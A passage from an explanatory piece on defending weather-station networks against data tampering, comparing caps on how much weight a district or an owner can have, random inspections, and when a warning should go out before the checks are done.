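Zhu and colleagues designed the scheme to guard against false alarms and wasted battery power, so concealment was not their main concern. A flood-warning service would worry more about concealment and might choose a threshold of three. Requiring some endorsements from outside the district would stop a local cluster from fabricating an event alone, but the network would then reject reports of any real storm that stayed inside the district.

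### Limiting the influence of a place or an owner

An influence cap limits how much weight one group of sensors can have. Suppose the aggregator gives the district's own stations 40% of the weight in the district estimate and takes the rest from a forecast and stations elsewhere. The four false stations then hold 23% of the weight instead of 57%, and their 3 °C offset moves the estimate by 0.69 °C instead of 1.71 °C.

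This cap also limits how far the estimate moves in response to real weather. If the whole district warms by 3 °C and the outside sources don't register it, the estimate rises by only 1.2 °C.

Capping each owner's weight has much smaller drawbacks. Suppose one owner runs the four compromised stations, three other owners run one station each, and no owner may have more than a quarter of the weight. The false readings now move the estimate by 0.75 °C. But if the district really warms by 3 °C, every owner's stations record it, and the estimate rises by the full 3 °C. The standard error increases from 0.19 to 0.23 °C.

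An owner cap works because a storm affects neighbouring stations regardless of who owns them, while an attacker's access may well depend on who owns them. The cap fails if the attacker registers stations under several names, or if different owners bought the same flawed model of station. A cap on each manufacturer would help with the second problem.

It also needs several owners in each district, so placement matters. The World Meteorological Organization (2026) published guidance on how global observing systems should develop, partly in response to more extreme weather and new demands from aviation. A service that adds stations for such reasons could choose sites and owners that also make tampering harder, at little extra cost. Illiano recommends adding attestation for the extreme case in which an attacker has compromised most of the sensors.

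### Inspections and delays

An inspector can find things that the readings don't show, such as a covered gauge or a heat source beside a thermometer. If an inspector visits one randomly chosen station out of 50 every week, the chance of visiting at least one of the district's four attacked stations during a four-week attack is 28%. For an attack that lasts a year, the chance is almost 99%.

Random inspections would probably have caught the rain-gauge fraud, because it left physical damage and went on for months, but they would almost never interrupt a temperature spike that lasts a few minutes. Visits after a suspicious reading can still help, as in Paris, where Météo-France found physical evidence on the instrument. The visits must be unannounced, and travel makes them expensive in remote areas.

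*The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), an article by Monique Kuglitsch, Jesper Dramsch and two colleagues, calls for continuous monitoring of stations and human review of doubtful data and forecasts. It also recommends that station operators, weather services and forecasting centres tell each other about anomalies, since none of them can protect the whole chain alone. The advice is not an official standard, but two of the writers work close to the systems at risk, at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the European Commission's research centre.

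The article points out that careful checks take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule. Some decisions can wait longer than others, however. In the radar example, when the radar showed nothing, there was a 9% chance that the storm was fabricated. A flood-warning service should probably still issue the warning, because the storm is much more likely to be real and people need time to leave. An insurer that bases payouts on the same gauges can wait a week for someone to inspect them.
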